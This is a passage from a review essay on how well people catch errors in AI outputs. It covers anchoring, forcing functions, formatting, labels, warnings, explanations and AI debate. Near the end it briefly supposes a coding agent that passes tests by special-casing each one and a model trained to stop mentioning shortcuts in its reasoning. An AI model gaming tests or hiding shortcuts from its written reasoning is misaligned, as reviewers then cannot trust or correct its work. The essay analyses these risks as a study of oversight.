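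The type of error is probably only part of the explanation, because ease of checking matters too. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of the figures with spelling errors, such as mixed-up digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong cell of the table. A figure from the wrong cell is very plausible, since it is a real number from the right company for another year or category of emissions, but participants could check it against the source table on the same screen. A doctor who doubts an expanded abbreviation may instead have to go back to the original note.

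Having the source on the screen helped much less when people had to interpret it. Participants caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

### The cost of correcting

Beck and colleagues tested what makes people accept wrong suggestions. Each participant checked ten tables. Each table had a line above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors.

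They varied three conditions independently, which made eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, and the other half only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong.

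People who had to type the right value when they objected to a figure objected less often, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but a regression that controlled for other differences showed no change. The extra work therefore seems to have made people less willing to object, but not clearly better or worse at judging the figures. The effect was weak, but it is undesirable in any review where a missed error does more harm than a needless correction.

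The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference. This only slightly weakens the objection that ten correct cases produced the mammography result, because three tables are a short introduction and some participants may not have noticed that the early suggestions were wrong. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

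The bonus had no clear effect either. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, people solving mazes accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Money also can't do much to help reviewers catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognise.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. However, they also rejected more correct figures, and suspicion was an advantage in this test because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. The result therefore does not establish that sceptics make better reviewers.

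Typing one number is much less work than repairing a clinical draft. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* describes Dartmouth research on 146,000 messages between patients and their physicians. The researchers found that editing an AI draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at a Kyoto eye department, 17 physicians wrote discharge documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each summary 59 seconds faster on average, but the 95% interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. They were slower on referrals. If careful editing saves little or no time, a doctor in a hurry may save time with a draft only by checking it less.

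Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags. Objecting then takes a reviewer no more work than agreeing. This would be easy to arrange for data labels, but harder for a letter that one doctor has to sign.

### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to delay the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes people think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples from these fields, such as checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

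Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. Participants chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates and picked a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, and it correctly identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in 75% of cases.

Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence score. The forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation, but only after participants gave their own answer, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button, depending on the design.

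| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately were 41 points less accurate than people who never saw it. The forcing designs reduced this gap by 19 points, but people who used them still did much worse than people without the AI.

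Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so people must have done worse with forcing when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient on about 67% of the others with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing is therefore most useful when missed errors are especially harmful. The figures combine the three forcing designs, so they do not show that giving an answer first works better than waiting or clicking a button.

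Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* also reports that participants disliked the designs, and that the people who benefited most already tended to think things through. The people most likely to accept a wrong answer may therefore gain the least from these safeguards. The article also quotes a view that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate the extra effort, while consumers usually abandon systems that require it.

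Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In another study it describes, people relied less on wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when given no explanation, and less still when shown the full solution. Withholding information that reviewers need to check an answer can therefore backfire. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, had already urged caution about claims that a small nudge to think produces a large effect.

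The reviewer's own first answer can also become an anchor. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage recommendations more when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. A reviewer who starts with a wrong answer may therefore reject a correct AI recommendation.

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output also works better for ratings than for letters. A radiologist can choose a category quickly, but a physician who has already written a whole reply has no use for a draft. A quicker method would be for the physician to first list the few points the reply must contain, such as the likely diagnosis and any urgent warning. In principle, this would help most with omissions, because the physician could check the draft against the list. This is only a suggestion and would need a trial.

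### Leaving out the recommendation

An AI can also help people explore the evidence for different possibilities and leave the conclusion to them, without ever recommending an answer. Benk and Miller (2026) call this a hypothesis-driven design. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, they compared it with recommendation-driven designs in an experiment with 290 people.

Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The AI material came from GPT-4, and the researchers selected it to be right 70% of the time. One of the five groups had no AI. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation.

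The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d'), but they did differ in the criterion, which here measures how much evidence people wanted before saying a theme was present, rather than before objecting to the AI. The baseline criterion was 1.16, which is cautious. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21. Without a recommendation, it fell by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

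Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because accuracy figures do not reveal it. Whether the bias does harm depends on the task, and people in this experiment were very cautious to begin with. In Benk and Miller's example of a forensic analyst matching a suspect to digital files, accepting a false match could be much worse than missing a real one.

The experiment is also weak evidence for choosing the hypothesis-driven design over a plain recommendation. Their criteria differed by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.06, so the two may not really differ. The evidence against a recommendation with an explanation is stronger. Benk and Miller did not report results separately for the puzzles the AI got wrong, so the experiment does not show which design helps people catch more of its errors. People took longer with the hypothesis-driven design, averaging 48.5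 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

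## Length, tone and the label "AI-generated"

An AI output can influence a reviewer even when it recommends nothing. A long, fluent, confident answer with headings and bold type looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. That is a fair guess with human writers, since people who don't understand a topic usually struggle to write three well-organised paragraphs about it. A language model can write them whether its answer is right or wrong, so polish is weak evidence that the answer is right.

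Reviewers may rely on polish anyway, because checking facts takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked the errors in AI answers and another rated the same answers for quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. As an attention check, the researchers also included some answers to the wrong question. Crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although an answer can be off-topic and still true. A bad overall impression seems to have made them see factual errors, and a good one could presumably make them miss some.

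A polished answer might be more popular, more believable or harder to find errors in. Each effect needs its own evidence, and much of the evidence on formatting is about popularity.

### Formatting and preference

Compar:IA is a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes. Answers with more bold type, headers and lists won more often, even after the researchers allowed for which models had written them.

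Long answers also tend to have more bold type and more lists, so the effects of these features are hard to separate. When the researchers analyzed all the features together, an answer's odds of winning rose by 11% with each standard deviation increase in bold type and by 8% with each standard deviation increase in length. Lists no longer made a reliable difference. The effect of bold type is small, since an 11% rise in the odds would turn an even contest into a win rate of about 53%. Varied vocabulary had a stronger association, at 17%.

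These are associations, and a longer or better-organised answer may deserve to win. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better. The votes don't record whether anyone noticed a mistake. To learn whether bullet points or bold type hide errors, researchers would have to show reviewers the same wrong answer with and without that formatting.

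*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) bears more directly on error detection. Evaluators who scored AI answers over three rounds favoured dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible or relevant. The density hid contradictions and factual errors from them. These observations do not show how many more errors the evaluators would have found in sparser answers.

### Assertive wording

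Hosking and colleagues also tested tone by giving models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asking crowdworkers to mark the errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Complex language made no clear difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

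Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The crowdworkers' totals include both real catches and false alarms, so they don't show whether the cautious tone improved detection. It may have made people more suspicious without making them better at finding errors, like the warning banner in the invented example of the three displays.

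Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, so training on human approval can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

### Longer answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be right. In the experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers from older models such as GPT-3.5. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers also varied how sure the AI sounded, which had a strong effect of its own.

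People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

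Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI's. A longer explanation gave them more reasons to believe the answer, but few that they could check. A physicist, by contrast, might find the faulty step in a long explanation of a physics problem.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured error detection directly in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions, such as whether an argument depends on a certain assumption. Seven of the answers contained a planted error. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and they were divided into three groups by length. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's estimates.

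| Length | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Correct answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 29% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 19% | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 21% | 0.32 |

If these figures are right, participants could not tell correct short answers from wrong ones at all, but did much better with medium-length answers. The researchers had predicted that medium-length answers would do best, which makes the result slightly more credible.

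But the evidence is very thin. The intervals are wide and overlap, and the researchers set the boundaries between the groups after they had the answers. The groups also contained different questions. Seven wrong answers across three groups is only two or three per group, so a single obvious mistake among the medium-length answers could have produced much of the advantage. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but with so few questions it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the questions.

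The errors were also unusual, because the researchers changed the final yes-or-no conclusion and left the reasoning above it intact. Each wrong answer therefore contradicted itself. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A reader can catch such an error by comparing the last line with the rest, which would not work if the reasoning were wrong. This makes the experiment a poor basis for choosing a word limit. Friedman and colleagues suggest a better test, with answers of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

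### Labels that name AI as the source

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether a label such as "AI-generated" makes reviewers more careful. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader. In some exercises, four answers were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In others, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades.

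| | Average distance from the fair score, human label | Average distance from the fair score, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Score too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away. When the score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label, based on an adjusted difference of 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). The simple averages in the table differ by only about 14%.

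When the score was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. The interval for lenient scores was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but an analysis of all the teachers together found that the label's effect depended on whether the error was harsh or lenient. Under both labels, the teachers' grades were further from the fair score when the error was lenient than when it was harsh.

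The list showed which answers were correct, so the teachers only had to count them. The experiment therefore measures their willingness to overrule a score more than their ability to find a hidden mistake.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is mixed. A statistical analysis attributed about 73% of the effect to teachers thinking the AI grader more able. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's, whether the scores were harsh or lenient. They gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had already done.

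The label seemed to have a larger effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences could be due to chance. In Pearson and colleagues' face-recognition task, people followed advice about equally often under either label. An AI label can therefore increase deference in one task and have little effect in another.

Labelling code as AI-generated does seem to hold reviewers' attention for longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others.

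Participants looked at code labelled "AI-generated" for longer, especially when it was complex. On one 25-line section they spent about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60%. The length of their eye jumps did not change. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so the researchers concluded that participants were no more thorough, although many believed they had been.

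Eye movements are an indirect measure of thoroughness. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many each participant found. The extra time could have helped participants find more of them, because an earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs.

The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review. Some treated it as a list of requirements and checked the code against it, which they could not have done if the label had contained only the words "AI-generated".

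Twelve participants changed what they looked for when they saw the "AI-generated" label. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistencies, while those who trusted it less looked for errors in logic. The label's effect on whether a reviewer catches a logical error could therefore depend on how much the reviewer trusts AI.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A warning goes further than a label by telling reviewers that the output may be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on warnings, with 616 participants in total. Participants sorted images of fictional tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI system suggested an answer for each of the first 60 samples, and participants sorted another 25 without it. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours.

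The table shows how often participants sorted that kind of sample wrongly. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two groups of nearly equal size.

| Experiment and message | With AI suggestions | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
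| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the suggestions were wrong made fewer errors than people who saw no figure, though the difference was statistically reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the groups that saw "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ reliably.

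In the second experiment, the general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes cut errors by almost half while the suggestions were on the screen. Participants did no worse on the samples the AI got right, so the warning did not just make them reject more suggestions. This was possible because anyone who doubted a suggestion could easily look at the sample and see which colour was in the majority.

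The third experiment used the same warning and task, and the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People with AI suggestions sorted about a third of the misleading samples wrongly, compared with 4% for people working alone. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped once the AI was off, because the warned group no longer differed reliably from people who had never had AI suggestions, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so the evidence for this benefit is weak.

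People who followed the wrong suggestions generally knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both AI-assisted groups said they had noticed errors, and those people estimated the error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%. A warning that AI is fallible gives such people little new information, and they still need to know which suggestions to doubt.

A warning can also fail because people are already sceptical. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three deliberately ambiguous cases that each fitted two diagnoses. The students chose a diagnosis and then read an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their answer 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it. Because students rarely changed their answers even without the warning, it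 had little room to reduce the rate. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so the trial measured whether students took advice, not whether they caught errors.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, and a warning can affect doubt without affecting the other two. In one study they describe, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. General scepticism can also do harm, since the sceptics in the experiment by Beck and colleagues rejected more correct figures.

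These results suggest that a general warning is most likely to change behaviour when people would otherwise follow the AI and can check its answer at a glance. Even then it may fail, as it did in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. When checking is difficult, a warning may make reviewers more doubtful without helping them find the error.

More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people checked for errors better on three kinds of task after reading where the AI tended to fail. A hospital could tell doctors that the AI often expands abbreviations wrongly in its drafts, so that they know to check for this.

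## Explanations, reasoning steps and opposing arguments

A doctor who is warned that an AI often expands abbreviations wrongly knows what to check, but not whether a particular expansion is wrong. An explanation gives reasons for a single answer. It can take forms such as a short argument, a few highlighted words or a list of steps. If the answer is wrong, the reviewer may be able to find the fault in the reasons.

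There are two main accounts of how explanations affect reviewers. In the first, explanations mostly persuade, making people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. In the second, an explanation helps when checking the explanation takes less work than doing the task. Both can be true, because an explanation that a reviewer can't check may still be convincing.

### Explanations that persuade

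For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. All participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the most influential words in a review or, for a logic question, gave a short argument that the researchers had prepared in support of the AI's answer.

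Explanations made no reliable difference to total accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the totals.

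The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed a few obvious errors and become more careful.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in fact-checking. Each participant judged 20 claims written to be hard to verify. People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, and people who also read an explanation from GPT-3.5 were right 74% of the time. On the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, however, the explanation reduced accuracy from 49% to 35%. Participants often said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation. When they overruled a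 wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

Each group had only 16 people, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. But Jain and colleagues also found that raters relied too much on a newer AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their main example is the maze task that Vasconcelos and colleagues used. If an AI names an exit without an explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

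How an explanation is displayed can matter as much as the information it contains. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighted routes helped people on hard mazes, but the same routes written out as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

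Arithmetic can be almost as easy to check. Suppose a bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile is 6 inches across, and an AI calculates the area as 60 square feet. Its steps show the width of 60 inches converted to 5 feet and the length of 120 inches converted to 12 feet. Anyone who knows that a foot is 12 inches can see that the length should be 10 feet and the area 50 square feet.

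Suppose an AI recommends giving a patient with sepsis a large volume of fluid because their blood pressure is low and their lactate is high. The doctor can confirm both readings in seconds, but the recommendation could still be wrong, perhaps because the patient has a weak heart. To find out, the doctor has to consider the whole case, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Confirming the readings may even make the doctor more confident in a bad recommendation.

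Some explanations expose an AI's medical error. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung as its evidence. They think such cases are rare, because an AI often makes a wrong decision for a believable reason. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a reviewer who spots it may reject a correct answer.

Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 tasks from earlier studies, checking whether people with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and the combination did better in all five. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so without explanations too. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available. The maze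 experiments are better evidence because the researchers directly varied how much effort checking took. Even there, they drew every wrong route through a wall, so the explanation always contained a visible sign of the error, whereas a language model's explanation may not contain one.

### Four layouts of the same solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether layout alone can make reasoning easier to check. They randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four layouts and analysed results from 125. With no time limit, each student judged whether each of ten solutions to grade-school maths problems was correct and named the faulty step if it was not. The solutions had four to seven steps.

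The baseline was ordinary text. The stepwise version showed one step at a time, the pseudo-code version showed each step as a line of simple code, and the graph version showed quantities as boxes joined by operations. These three versions also kept the problem and a summary of it beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
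|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were reliably more accurate with each of the three interactive layouts than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy, but the number of solutions they judged correctly did not differ reliably among the three. The evidence therefore does not show that a graph is better than stepwise text. It also does not show which feature helped, because the interactive layouts shared several. No two layouts differed reliably in the time students took. The paper prints the same overall test result for judgements, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

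Zhou and colleagues describe the first column as an error detection rate, but it seems to count all ten judgements. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked everything as wrong without reading would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average for any layout. A layout could raise this score just by making students more suspicious.

A false-alarm rate would help to rule this out, but results for the correct solutions appear only in an appendix chart. Each student saw one correct solution, so there were only about 31 judgements of correct solutions per layout. The results for faulty steps are more convincing, because a student who was merely suspicious would not know which of several steps was wrong. The share of faulty steps identified rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

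The experiment used planted errors and problems that these students could have solved themselves. A clear layout helps a reviewer follow the steps and see which numbers feed into which, but it does not supply the knowledge needed to judge a step. A graph of a long calculation might help a physicist check it, but it wouldn't let someone who doesn't know the physics judge the steps. A graph of several hundred steps could also be harder to read than text. The experiment supports using structured layouts when reviewers can judge each step, but it provides little evidence about work beyond their expertise.

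### Arguments for both answers

An AI can also argue for each possible answer, so that the reviewer sees more than the case for the AI's own answer. Si and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 to explain why each claim was true and why it was false, then showing both explanations side by side.

| | One explanation | Explanations for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy where the single explanation was wrong | 35% | 56% |
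| Human accuracy where the single explanation was right | 87% | 73% |

The two-sided display made people much less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but also less likely to benefit from a right one. The single explanation was right on 78% of the claims, and at that rate these figures imply that showing both sides would lower total accuracy by about six points. Showing both sides would raise accuracy only if the single explanation were wrong on more than 40% of claims. It could still be worthwhile at a lower error rate if following a wrong explanation did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

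One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. The supporting explanation repeated this, and the opposing one correctly gave his rank as fifth. A reviewer who sees both knows which fact to look up, but if they can't look it up, they have to choose the explanation that sounds better. The most common reason people gave for their decisions was that one side seemed stronger.

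In about a quarter of their reasons, people said that both explanations supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 had sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given, which was a useful clue that people would not get from a model that can argue well for anything.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

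Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign. That answer is wrong about half the time, so the consultant is much less reliable than an ordinary assistant.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with access to reference sources, in 448 debate sessions and 448 adviser sessions. The two adviser rows below are calculated from the study's detailed results.

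| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

The single adviser was persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Judges were much more accurate with debate than with an adviser who was wrong, and much less accurate than with one who was right. On these figures, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave judges more accurate overall than debate would. But they would also accept many of its errors, which a reviewer is supposed to catch. The 70% is only a rough guide, because people might treat an adviser differently once they knew it was usually right.

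Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over the single adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views and under five points among sceptics, though the smaller advantage could be due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the newest human results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser.

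The comparison is hard to interpret because the debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and people who started below 50% could improve by guessing. The nine-point gap between the final scores could also be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 100 people. Another group read a debate and then discussed it with other participants. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and did not improve further after the discussion. This gives some support for debate, although the rise was not reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

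The order of the arguments can also affect judgement. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that when debaters took turns, the judge favoured the one who spoke second. Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write each round at the same time, and prepared every debate in both orders. A review screen that always showed the case against an answer last could create a similar bias.

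### When a knowledge gap helps

Debate is meant for cases where the AIs know more than the judge. Some experiments create that gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. Carro and colleagues cite two such studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which debate helped. A 2024 study of AI judges found that, without hidden information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

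When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, they can easily close the gap by quoting the relevant passage. In some of these experiments, software verified the quotations, so the judge could rely on them. If the debaters instead reason better than the judge, the honest one may have a correct argument that the judge can't follow, and the judge then has to go by how convincing each side sounds.

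The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues mostly lacked relevant facts. In one debate, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, a debater pointed out that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973 and that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Such facts can help someone who believes supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiment does not show how well they would do if they could check such statements.

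AI judges with no planted beliefs already knew most of the answers, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. The 2024 study found that debate could also do harm when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. Together, these results suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Carro and colleagues describe this interpretation as tentative, and they did not vary the gap directly. The human judges are also evidence against it, because they presumably faced the largest gap and still improved.

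In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges on code and logic problems, with one model proposing an answer and another criticising it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the pairings where debate failed, judges checked far less once a critic was involved, which resembles complacency in people.

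Removing the rebuttal rounds did not measurably affect the judges, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. If this holds for people, reviewers could read an answer and one critique of it instead of a long exchange. The critique would be most useful if it named something reviewers could test, such as an input that makes a program fail.

### Reasoning that leaves something out

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out something that influenced the answer, but a reviewer may treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

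Fok and Weld argue that such omissions matter little when the reviewer only needs to check a single answer. If the tile calculation is correct at every step, the area is 50 square feet, even if the model found the answer in some other way. But reviewers sometimes need to know how the model did the work. For example, a coding agent could pass its tests by writing a special case for each one, and a developer who read only its reasoning would not find out unless the reasoning mentioned it.

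Training could also make reasoning less informative. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many and no longer mentioning them. Anyone who read only the reasoning would see the same apparent improvement in both cases.

A reviewer who sees a model describe taking a shortcut has good reason to reject the work. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is much weaker evidence that the model took none, especially if training has penalised it for mentioning them. A clearer layout, such as a graph of the reasoning steps, would not solve this problem because it can't show a step the model never wrote down. The reviewer would have to read the code itself or run it on inputs the model had not seen.

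## Confidence scores and words of doubt

A reviewer who can't tell from an AI's reasoning whether its work is sound has to test the work, and testing everything takes too long. A confidence score could help the reviewer choose what to test. If the software put 30% beside "ten minutes" in the orthodontic note and 95% beside every other line, the orthodontist would know where to look first. A single "98% confidence" above the whole note would not show the orthodontist which line to check, and might encourage them to sign it.

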